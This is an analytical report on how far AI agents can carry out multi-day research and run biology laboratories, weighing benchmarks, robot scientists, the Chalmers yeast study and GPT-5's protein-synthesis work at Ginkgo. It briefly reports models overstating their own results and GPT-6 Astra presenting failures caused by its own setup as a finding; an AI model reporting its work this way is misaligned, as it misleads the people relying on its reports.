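Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may prefer an approach that resembles their own. The division is still informative, because METR's software tasks most resemble the engineering. An agent can have a very long time horizon for building and running experiments and still produce research that its most qualified readers would reject.

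In several of these studies, models were weak at choosing a research direction. In Epoch's October round, they could suggest promising lines of research but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In November, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This may reflect the agents' limits or the researchers' wish to keep those decisions, so on its own it is weak evidence that the agents can't make them.

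Agents also judge their own work badly. The models in Epoch's training study overstated their results, and those in the November test preferred their own output to better work by people. In a project lasting several days, such an agent may mistake a mediocre result for a good one, then stop too early or build the rest of the project on it. A human reviewer at the end can catch the bad result, but only after days of wasted work.

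The third weakness is failing to see what matters in a set of results. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still put so much information into a chart that readers would have missed the point. Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

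Astra's mistake is particularly relevant to laboratory work. A biologist who uses too little of a reagent may also get no reading from a fifth of the samples, and has to work out whether the cells or the method caused this. An agent needs to question a surprising result in the same way before reporting it, and better software skills would not necessarily help it do so.

Models can improve on these weaknesses. Fable 5.2's work satisfied more of Epoch's standard in November than any model's had in October, and clients' freelance projects require plenty of judgment. But we have many measurements of how quickly agents are improving at well-specified software tasks and very few of how quickly they are learning to choose, doubt and select, so we can't assume that the two rates are the same.

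### What to ask of a benchmark

A judge who receives a high benchmark score as proof of multi-day autonomy should ask for the following.

- **Tasks of the claimed length.** A claim about three-day tasks needs results on tasks that take people about three days, with the number of tasks and the source of the human times. A length converted from a general index, or read from a curve beyond its data, is a forecast.
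- **The share of finished work that met the standard.** An average of 82% across a grading list can coexist with a pass rate of zero.
- **Success with and without help.** The developer should report unaided successes separately and say what any human help contained.
- **Every assignment, including the awkward ones.** Leaving out uncertain outcomes can raise or lower the score. The judge should see how it changes if all of them count as failures, and how many assignments proved impossible.
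- **People's results on the same assignments.** Without these, nobody can say whether a 50% success rate reflects a weak agent or a badly written set of requests.
- **Some tasks that leave the approach open.** The developer should choose problems whose solutions were not public when the model was trained, and have experts assess the result without knowing who produced it.
- **The agent's own report.** The judge should compare the agent's conclusions with its logs and data, since an overstated success is worse for an absent user than an admitted failure.

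A company could answer most of these questions with assignments it already has. It would choose 60, each expected to take about three days, and randomly give half to agents and half to employees. Both groups would receive the same briefs and could ask the same manager for clarification. A reviewer who didn't know who had done the work would accept or reject each result. If the agents succeeded half the time, 30 assignments would be enough to estimate their success rate to within about 18 percentage points. The employees' half would take about 90 working days, but little of that time would be wasted because the company wanted the work done anyway.

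## What running a biology experiment without people requires

An agent that writes software can reach everything it needs through a computer. A biology experiment also depends on living cells, liquids and machines, and an agent can't tell from its own commands what these have done. Somebody or something has to fill the machines, check the samples and clean up afterwards.

### One experiment, step by step

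Suppose a laboratory is trying to find out how much salt halves the growth rate of baker's yeast, and why salt slows its growth. There are two likely explanations. Salty liquid draws water out of cells, as any concentrated solution does, and the sodium may also be toxic. The first round tests eight salt levels, including zero, in a plastic plate with 96 small wells. Each level gets ten wells, and the other 16 contain no yeast, to provide baseline readings without growth.

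The table shows who can do each step in a well-equipped laboratory.

| Step | Software | Robots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and hypothesis | Searches past work; proposes explanations and predictions | – | Set the goal and the limits |
| Design | Chooses salt levels, controls, repeats and positions on the plate | – | Review the plan |
| Protocol | Writes and checks instructions for each machine | – | Supply missing details; approve |
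| Materials | Checks the stock and places orders | Fetch items from automated storage | Approve spending; unpack and load |
| Liquid handling | Schedules the work and checks commands | Dispense salt solution, nutrients and yeast | Load tips and plates; clear jams and spills |
| Incubation | Sets temperature, shaking and duration | Move the plate into the incubator | Clean and repair |
| Measurement | Starts the instrument and stores the data | Carry the plate to the instrument | Calibrate and service |
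| Quality control | Tests the controls and flags odd wells | Photograph or remeasure the plate | Investigate unfamiliar faults |
| Analysis | Fits growth curves and estimates uncertainty | – | Review the conclusions |
| Next round | Ranks possible experiments and picks one | – | Approve the choice |

The last column describes common practice, not a technical limit. A laboratory could buy a machine for many of these jobs, but each new machine would also need loading, cleaning and repair.

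### Choosing what to test

Even a simple design can give a wrong result. If the saltiest wells are all at the edge of the plate, where water evaporates fastest, they become saltier during the run and the yeast seems less tolerant of salt than it is. Software can prevent this by assigning positions at random.

Choosing the next experiment is harder. Once the first round has found the salt level that halves growth, a good second round would replace the salt with sorbitol, a sugar alcohol that draws water out of cells but contains no sodium. If sorbitol slows the yeast just as much, there is little reason to think sodium is the cause. Testing more salt levels would give a smoother curve but would not help determine whether sodium or water loss slows growth.

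Machines have chosen experiments before, within narrow limits. King describes Adam, a robot scientist of the 2000s that studied yeast genes. Its software represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that could distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis from the results. People had defined the field of study and the form a hypothesis could take.

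Today's general-purpose agents have far more knowledge than Adam but are poor at this choice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. It graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that involved identifying something, but 21% on those that involved choosing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

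In one task, a compound that kills cells also switched on a particular signal early, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. The researchers reran the task with GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence that told it to give the top rank to the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints reversed all five of the failed decisions the researchers tried them on.

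The hints contained no biology, so the agent already had the knowledge it needed. But a colleague who gave such a hint would be making a scientific judgment, so a judge should count the hint as an intervention. The test is limited because each agent attempted each task only once, and another good laboratory might have decided differently. Reilly and colleagues' company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers, so the company benefits if agents appear to need them.

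### From a plan to a protocol

A scientist can ask a colleague to grow yeast at eight salt levels for a day, but a robot needs the volume for every well, the order in which to add the liquids, the temperature and the shaking speed. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tested whether an agent could supply these details from a plain-language request. The researchers connected Claude models to software that schedules laboratory equipment and ran the tests in simulated laboratories, without living cells.

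In the main test, which involved mixing coloured liquids, the agent wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). One failure came from a missing line of code, and the other protocol mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. At that rate, a laboratory that needed five new protocols a week would get at least one faulty one in about one week out of seven.

The agent struggled more when a request left out something important. The researchers asked for a procedure to purify drugs by crystallisation, based on one that a real laboratory uses. The agent's first version optimised only the yield, while the laboratory's procedure also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. When the agent had a tool for asking questions, it noticed that the request did not name the objectives and asked about them.

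Angelopoulos and colleagues found that most errors came from guessing instead of asking. Their software checks whether each machine exists and each setting is within range, but a protocol can pass these checks and still be wrong. In the yeast study, for example, an agent might leave out the step of shaking the plate, and the yeast would sink to the bottom of the wells and distort the readings.

The agent needs the user's approval before it changes anything in the laboratory, though it can submit a campaign of 30 experiments as a single job. That approval counts as an intervention under the strict rule, and otherwise only if the user also corrects the plan.

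### At the bench

According to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, the work after the hypothesis is often the harder part: ordering materials, setting up notebook entries, running the test and capturing the data. An agent can order salt and nutrients for the yeast study, but somebody usually has to unpack the delivery and put each bottle where the robot will look for it.

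The robot then has to put the right amount of liquid in each well. Low-cost liquid-handling robots typically can't sense whether liquid has entered the tip, so they may miss an air bubble, a partial dose or a tip that has fallen off. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes completing an action from obtaining valid evidence. A pump can carry out its command while the volume it delivered remains unknown.

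Google has tried to catch some errors before the robot moves. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to plan the next round. 张 (2026) explains in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the work, that a system called VERID keeps a digital twin of the workbench, a continually updated record of the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of tips. Before sending a command, VERID uses this record to check for collisions, attempts to draw from an empty well and containers of the wrong type.

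A digital twin can only be as accurate as the information it receives. If a bubble stops the robot from dispensing and no sensor detects the problem, the twin will record a full well. VERID keeps video and logs of each run, which help researchers trace such a fault afterwards. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

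People also step in when robots fail in laboratories that run overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and test powders to make new materials. The work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or the powder runs out, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an email and a chat alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. A-Lab doesn't handle living cells, which could spoil during such a delay.

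Some laboratories want people to make physical repairs from a distance too. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people steer a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. The operators finished an interrupted transfer of a glass vial, replaced a missing vial holder and picked up a vial that the robot had dropped. The faults were simulated but ordinary. Many automated laboratories rely on objects being in exact positions, so a run can stop because of a small shift that a person doing the same work wouldn't have noticed.

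Connecting the machines is another obstacle. A-Lab's researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common way for agents to operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robot arms, which Anthropic says cuts the time needed to connect them from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard works with any device with a programmable interface, so an older instrument with only a start button would still need something to press it. Agents using the standard can sometimes recover from hardware errors without help, though Anthropic doesn't say how often.

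### Checking the result

The instrument that measures the yeast shines light through each well. More yeast makes the liquid cloudier, so the software can estimate growth from the change in cloudiness. It can also check whether the plate as a whole is good enough to use. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, name the Z′-factor as a common measure for this in large screening experiments. It compares the gap between two sets of control wells with the variation within each set:

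*Z*′ = 1 − 3(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂) / |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|,

where *μ* is the average reading of each set and *σ* its standard deviation.

Suppose the wells with yeast but no salt average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the wells without yeast average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Z*′ is then about 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.5 for a good test. If a partly blocked tip raises the first standard deviation to 0.15, *Z*′ falls to 0.43 and the software can reject the plate.

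The software may still fail to detect a problem or identify its cause. If salt-tolerant bacteria get into the yeast stock, they will make the saltiest wells cloudy and the yeast will seem hardier than it is. The wells without yeast will stay clear, so *Z*′ may look fine. An experienced technician might notice an odd smell or check a drop under a microscope. Fox and Martens describe automated laboratories as brittle when they encounter clogs, unexpected solids or contamination, which technicians handle routinely.

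Controls help an agent distinguish a discovery from a fault. In one of Google's tests, the system seemed to have found a better molecule for recognising the protein myoglobin, but a control showed that the molecule didn't recognise it. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. It could correct the error because the experiment included the right control, which again depends on good design.

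Tests of data analysis often leave out messy results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because charts selected for scientific papers may not show the failed experiments and ambiguous images that biologists see every day. The benchmark tests how well agents interpret data, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could produce the data.

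### Three claims about an autonomous laboratory

When a laboratory describes itself as autonomous, it may mean any of the following:

- **The system chooses the experiments.** The results of one round have to change what it does in the next.
- **The system operates the equipment.** Its commands move the liquids and start the instruments without a person carrying them out.
- **Nobody is needed in the room.** The laboratory can also restock, clean and repair itself for the stated time.

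A system can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, call a laboratory "piecewise" when an algorithm chooses each experiment but a person carries it out and enters the results. A conventional screening robot operates the equipment but works through a list of experiments that people wrote. A laboratory can also run all night with nobody present because a person loaded it for one long measurement.

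An experiment can still need people when nobody is in the room. A-Lab runs overnight with a student on call, and Wu and colleagues' operators could work from another building. Customers of a cloud laboratory submit experiments over the internet and never enter the room, but the provider's staff may be there all day.

Volk and Abolhasani suggest reporting how long a laboratory has run with and without human help. One of their own chemical reactors could run for up to a month, but somebody had to make fresh supplies of an ingredient that went bad within two days. They report an assisted lifetime of a month and an unassisted lifetime of two days. The unassisted lifetime is the relevant measure for Amodei's autonomy criterion.

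*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between robotic, self-driving and "dark" laboratories. Robotic laboratories carry out set operations. Self-driving laboratories use their results to choose later experiments. Dark laboratories are meant to keep running and handle faults, but their ability to recover is still immature.

Most published scales combine the claims into one number, and the numbers differ from scale to scale. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) puts self-driving laboratories at Level 3, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts them at Level 5. The next table shows where five scales place a laboratory that runs a closed loop.

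| Scale | Level of a closed-loop laboratory | What people still do at that level |
|---|---|---|
| King | 3, on a scale of 0 to 5 | Set the objective, the possible actions and the limits |
| Fox and Martens | 4, on a scale of 0 to 5 | Oversee goals and safety |
| Wu and colleagues | IV, on a scale of I to V | Intervene as little as possible |
| Volk and Abolhasani | Third of four | Choose the objective |
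| *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* | 5, full autonomy | Nothing |

The highest autonomy rating is hard to defend. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* gives A-Lab as its example of a laboratory that works entirely without human supervision, but Sisson reports that people set its direction, decide what to test next and repair it at night. Wu and colleagues rate A-Lab at Level IV, which allows some human intervention.

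Two other scales contain more useful tests. In *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, a system at the third of five levels needs a person when something unexpected happens, while one at the fourth can adapt to unusual conditions. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) assesses autonomy by authority to act, feedback from results and recovery from faults, and doesn't count a written plan as proof of high autonomy. A judge should ask for evidence of these abilities and ignore any level number given without its scale.

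### Whether directing technicians counts

An agent could also run the yeast study without robots by sending written instructions to a technician, who would fill the plate and report the readings. Amodei's essay allows this, but Anthropic's 2025 definition does not.

There is a good case for giving the agent credit for an experiment even if human technicians carry it out. The head of a human laboratory gets credit for its science, though they may not have done bench work in years. Technicians also handle clogs and spills better than robots do. An agent that could reliably choose the right experiment and interpret the result would be doing the part of the work that the LabBench agents did worst.

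The objection is that technicians also contribute skill and may correct a bad instruction without mentioning it. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people who have it can't put all of it into words.

A randomised trial suggests that AI advice could not easily replace laboratory experience in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone at the bench for eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. Access to AI did not significantly change how many people completed the work, although leading models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Both groups rated online videos as their most helpful resource, probably because showing a hand movement is easier than describing it.

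The trial shows that a high score on written questions is poor evidence that an AI system can get an experiment done by instructing inexperienced people. The advice may still have helped. The people with AI tended to get further through the steps, and so few in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Models have also improved since then.

Better tools may move some of the skill from the technician to the system. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes glasses with a camera that watches the wearer's hands and a display that flashes a warning when the wearer reaches for the wrong tube. A system that catches such mistakes deserves more credit for the bench work than one that sends a page of instructions and waits for the results.

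We would count a system that directs technicians as directing research independently, but not as operating a laboratory independently. A judge should record the two separately and have the technicians log everything they do that the system did not request. For example, if the system requests a photograph of a cloudy bottle and decides to discard the bottle, the system made the judgment, but if a technician replaces the bottle unprompted, the technician did. Repeating the experiment with less experienced technicians would show how much the result depended on skill that the instructions left out.

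### How many rounds fit into a week

Suppose each round of the yeast study takes one hour of model time to analyse the last results and plan the next test, six hours of robot time to prepare and measure the plate, and 24 hours of growth. If nothing goes wrong and nobody has to approve anything, a round takes 31 hours. A week has 168 hours, so the laboratory can complete five rounds with 13 hours to spare.

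Growth takes up 77% of each round, so a faster model would hardly help. A model that worked ten times as fast would shorten the round to 30.1 hours, allowing just under 5.6 rounds a week. Robots that worked twice as fast would allow six.

Waiting for people can take more time than either improvement would save. Suppose a scientist has to approve each plan and is available from nine to five, Monday to Friday. If the first approval comes at nine on Monday, the next plan is ready at four on Tuesday and is approved that day. The one after that is ready at eleven on Wednesday night and waits until Thursday morning. The following plan is ready on Friday afternoon, but the next is ready late on Saturday and waits until Monday. The laboratory completes four rounds a week and spends 44 hours waiting for approval.

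Faults also waste more time if they are detected late. If a camera detects a missing tip just after the robot has filled the plate, the laboratory can repeat the filling within a few hours, but if the error only becomes clear during analysis, the laboratory loses the whole round. Losing one round in five would reduce the total from 5.4 useful rounds a week to 4.3.

The robots are busy for only six hours in every 31, so they could run five yeast studies in rotation and complete about 27 plates a week. This would answer more questions at once, but no single study would go faster, because the agent would still have to wait for the yeast to grow before using each result.

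Ten consecutive rounds would take 310 hours, or nearly 13 days. If the robot uses a fresh tip whenever it adds liquid, it needs one tip for each of the 16 wells without yeast and two for each of the other 80, or 176 tips a round. Ten rounds would use 1,760 tips, which is more than 18 boxes, as well as ten plates and enough fresh nutrient to fill them. A small benchtop robot has room for about a dozen boxes and plates in total. Unless another machine restocks it and removes the waste, somebody will have to enter the room long before the tenth round, however well the agent has planned the experiment.

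## What AI-run biology laboratories have done

Since the 2000s, research groups have built laboratories in which software chooses biology experiments and robots carry them out. Comparing these laboratories with Amodei's criterion requires knowing who chose the problem, who designed the experiments, who or what handled the materials, how long the system ran between interventions, and what it found. No laboratory has done well on all five counts, and people contributed more to the best-known result than its headline suggests.

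### Robot scientists before language models

People chose the problem Adam worked on, which was to find the genes that encode certain enzymes yeast was known to make. In experiments that King and colleagues published in *Science* in 2009, Adam proposed candidate genes, tested strains that lacked them, and judged each proposal by how the strains grew. Robots did the bench work, though a technician had to add supplies and remove waste periodically. The researchers then checked Adam's conclusions with their own experiments. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment.

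King's second robot scientist, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs, including existing drugs that might treat neglected tropical diseases. Its software used earlier results to choose which compounds to test next, and gave less weight to competing explanations than Adam's did. King therefore regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. A laboratory like Eve can find a better drug or a cheaper recipe without finding out why it works.

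Rapp and colleagues took a similar approach to protein engineering in 2024 with a system called SAMPLE. They gave four software agents the same task of making an enzyme more resistant to heat. Each agent designed new versions of the enzyme, sent them to robots for testing and learned from the results how changes affected stability. The agents searched in different ways, but all four found enzymes at least 12°C more stable than the ones they started with, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. People had defined the search by choosing the enzyme, the range of possible designs and the property to improve.

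### The yeast study at Chalmers

The robot Eve now does the same kind of work as Adam. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, and Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes the result as a closed-loop laboratory for yeast research. In the study itself, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about calling the work autonomous.

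People chose the organism, the data and the type of question, which was whether feeding yeast a particular amino acid changes how well it withstands a harmful substance. Software produced the individual hypotheses. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, then used earlier measurements to link those patterns to the amounts of various amino acids in the cells. This gave 1,933 hypotheses. In one pattern, yeast strains that cope badly with lithium tended to contain little arginine, which suggested that extra arginine would protect yeast against lithium. (When the robots tested this, it didn't.)

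The language model did less than the title implies. One agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, explained each chosen hypothesis and planned an experiment. A second picked the best of several versions of the plan, and a third turned that version into a file that the laboratory's software could check and run. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary rule-based programs could have replaced the language model in some of these steps. The model also made mistakes with hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes reversing the direction of an effect.

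Robots mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared the cells for chemical analysis. People made the stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally carried plates between machines, and moved files between computers that weren't on the same network. They also reviewed every plan for safety. A lenient judge could ignore the safety reviews where the reviewer only approved the plan, but carrying a plate is part of the experiment. The researchers say that people supplied no intellectual input beyond setting the system's scope and limits, but they describe the workflow as "not fully automated". The study doesn't show the system running unattended for much longer than the 20-hour growth period.

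The system tested nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data it already had. In six of the nine, the supplement clearly changed how the yeast coped with the stress. The change went in the predicted direction in three of those six cases and the opposite direction in the other three, which is what we would expect from guessing. These results provide no evidence of predictive skill, though six cases are too few to rule it out.

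Each hypothesis also assumed that the supplement would build up inside the cells. Only one, about arginine and caffeine, was right about both the build-up and its effect. Arginine alone slowed growth slightly, but it made yeast much more sensitive to caffeine. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that both substances act through a group of proteins called TORC1, but the experiments did not test this.

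The failed predictions still produced information. For example, lysine protected yeast in very sugary liquid, although the software had predicted the reverse. According to the researchers, several of these interactions were new to science. The failures are kept in the database so that later work can use them. These findings are real but small, each showing that one substance changes the effect of another on yeast.

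Only one of the nine hypotheses came from the system's own experiments. After a test with formic acid, software ranked the substances in the yeast cells by how well they predicted growth. It then selected aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had in stock, and proposed that aminoadipate would protect yeast against formic acid. The next experiment found partial protection. But both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which the researchers warn may have affected the result. If each substance alone nearly stops growth, combining them can't double the damage, so aminoadipate may appear to protect the yeast even if it doesn't.

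In the same formic acid test, the software used another amino acid, alanine, as a control because it expected alanine to have no effect. Alanine almost cancelled out the formic acid's harm to the yeast and helped far more than the amino acid under test. The software did not follow this up in any of the nine hypotheses. A biologist might have dropped the original plan and investigated alanine instead.

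*Genesis* (2024), a paper on another robot scientist from King's group, argues that accurate models of yeast will require many closed-loop cycles. The Chalmers study completed one cycle in which a result led to a new hypothesis and a new experiment, but this is little evidence of whether the system would still be making progress after ten or a hundred cycles.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger loop. For six months, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein and robots in Boston tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the work in detail. ("Titer" here means grams of protein per litre.)

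The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria to make protein in a tube or well. The mixture also needs DNA with the instructions for the protein, a source of energy, salts and many other ingredients. GPT-5 had to find a mixture that made the protein as cheaply as possible.

People chose this problem. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told R&D World that the company set the direction and objective after brainstorming with OpenAI. The problem is well suited to automation because the target protein glows green, so an instrument can measure success from the light in each well, and because nobody has to keep cells alive between rounds.

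Each plate held up to 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, plus controls. Software checked that every design used available ingredients and permitted volumes. The robots then filled the plate, left it, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next batch.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
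| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began without examples or results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, the paper to beat, fuller data, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs using criteria written by experts |

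The six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, slightly fewer than the total of 29,527 mixtures that Smith and colleagues give. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, figures that apparently include work outside the six rounds.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

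#### What people did during the six months

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 filled in a recipe within a procedure that people had already gotten to work, so it didn't have to turn a plan into instructions for equipment.

The staff also made the experiment more reliable. In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 flagged that repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. People tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some that the robots dispensed badly and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%. GPT-5 could not have examined or fixed the solutions itself.

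Shetty describes first seeing a notebook entry by the model as "the really wild moment" (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). Some entries influenced later experiments. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, the staff bought those they could find, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Before it had seen Jewett's paper, GPT-5 had also proposed some of the ingredients that made Jewett's recipe cheap, such as ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. This is the strongest evidence that it contributed biological knowledge as well as many guesses.

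By the team's count, two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, an error in GPT-5's unit conversion left only glucose and ribose in every well. The robots ran the plate anyway, and it produced no protein. In the other, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The count includes only designs that had passed the software check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

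The project took six months, but the laboratory ran unattended for much shorter periods, though the preprint describes the types of human work without saying when each took place. The 580 plates come to about three a day, and each needed a separate plate of ingredients. Staff may have loaded several days' supplies at once, but a judge can't assume they did. R&D World calls the human role narrower than in traditional laboratory work but "far from zero".

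#### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. Jewett's recipe costs $1,676 a litre and produces 2.4 grams, which is $698 a gram. The new figures of $422 a gram and 3.04 grams a litre imply a cost of about $1,283 a litre. The new mixture is therefore 23% cheaper per litre and produces more protein.

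Most of the saving per litre probably didn't come from GPT-5's choices. The bacterial extract and the DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed both at lower amounts than Jewett had used, with 25% extract instead of 30% and 5 units of DNA instead of 8.7. GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. Smith and colleagues report that the cost of those ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, or from about $144 to $79 a litre. If the $26 applies to the record mixture, GPT-5's cheaper ingredients account for $65 of the $393 saved per litre, about a sixth.

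GPT-5 may have contributed more to the yield. The new mixtures made more protein with less extract, which would normally reduce the yield. But the staff improved both the extract and the DNA before round 4, when GPT-5 also gained internet access, better data and Jewett's paper. Results improved sharply, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. The benchmark yield also comes from Jewett's own publication. Running Jewett's recipe and GPT-5's with the same extract and DNA would be a fairer comparison.

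The record of $422 a gram comes from 2-millilitre tubes that staff handled manually, not from the robots' standard plates. The team retested promising recipes in the tubes because yields depend on how much oxygen reaches the mixture. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates' small wells. Another recipe did better across both formats, though its results varied widely between repeats. It cost $430 a gram in tubes and made about 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, compared with roughly 0.25 for Jewett's.

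OpenAI acknowledges that the project covered only one protein and one version of the method, and that it needed experienced people to improve protocols and handle reagents. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced six in amounts that a standard laboratory test could detect. A more sensitive test detected nine.

The project's participants also learned more about recipes than about biology. GPT-5 inferred, for example, that a cheap ingredient called spermidine raises yields. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre for mixtures with spermidine and 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and those mixtures may have been better in other ways. Testing the same mixture with and without spermidine would isolate its effect. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanations, including the one about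 spermidine, plausible but still in need of this kind of test.

### Design without control of the laboratory

Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse developed Robin, an AI system, and used it to look for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin used the results to choose further ones. The leading candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease.

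Robin then proposed an experiment to find out which genes the drug affects. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* reports that Robin analysed the data and suggested a possible mechanism and a new target for treatment. Robin's work therefore ranged from choosing the strategy to interpreting the results, a wider role than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. The evidence comes from cells, so it does not show whether the drug would help patients.

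Robin directed research but didn't operate a laboratory, so it arguably qualifies under Amodei's essay but does not qualify under Anthropic's 2025 definition. It could plan the next experiment quickly, but it could work unattended only until it needed a new measurement, when it had to wait for people to do the experiment.

OpenAI's protein-design work of November 2026 covered less of the scientific process. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five chosen targets. Specialised models also helped to supply sequences and select candidates for these proteins.

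About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News (November 2026), which summarised a report in *Nature*. That rate is high enough to be useful, because if each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). The rate will differ between targets, and a protein that binds may still be useless as a medicine. For the laboratory criterion, the result counts as evidence of the model's knowledge and design skill, but the model did not run the tests.

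### The cases compared

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who designed the experiments | Who or what handled the materials | Time between interventions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | People | Software | Robots; a technician restocked them | Until the next restocking | Functions of yeast genes |
| Eve, 2015 | People | Software chose compounds within a set test | Robots, with human support | Unclear | Candidate drugs for tropical diseases |
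| SAMPLE, 2024 | People | Software designed the enzymes | Robots, with human support | Unclear | Enzymes at least 12°C more stable |
| Chalmers yeast study, 2026 | People set the field; software chose hypotheses | Software and GPT-4o; people reviewed safety | Mostly robots; people made stocks and moved some plates | Unclear; growth took 20 hours | New interactions between nutrients and stresses |
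| GPT-5 at Ginkgo, 2026 | People | GPT-5 chose mixtures; people wrote protocols | Mostly robots; people prepared, loaded and did tube tests | Unclear; most plates took 20 hours | A protein recipe 40% cheaper |
| Robin | People chose the disease; Robin chose the strategy | Robin | People | Until the next bench experiment | A candidate drug and possible mechanism |
| GPT-6.2 proteins, 2026 | People | GPT-6.2, with specialised models | Outside the model's control | Not applicable | About 11% of designs bound |

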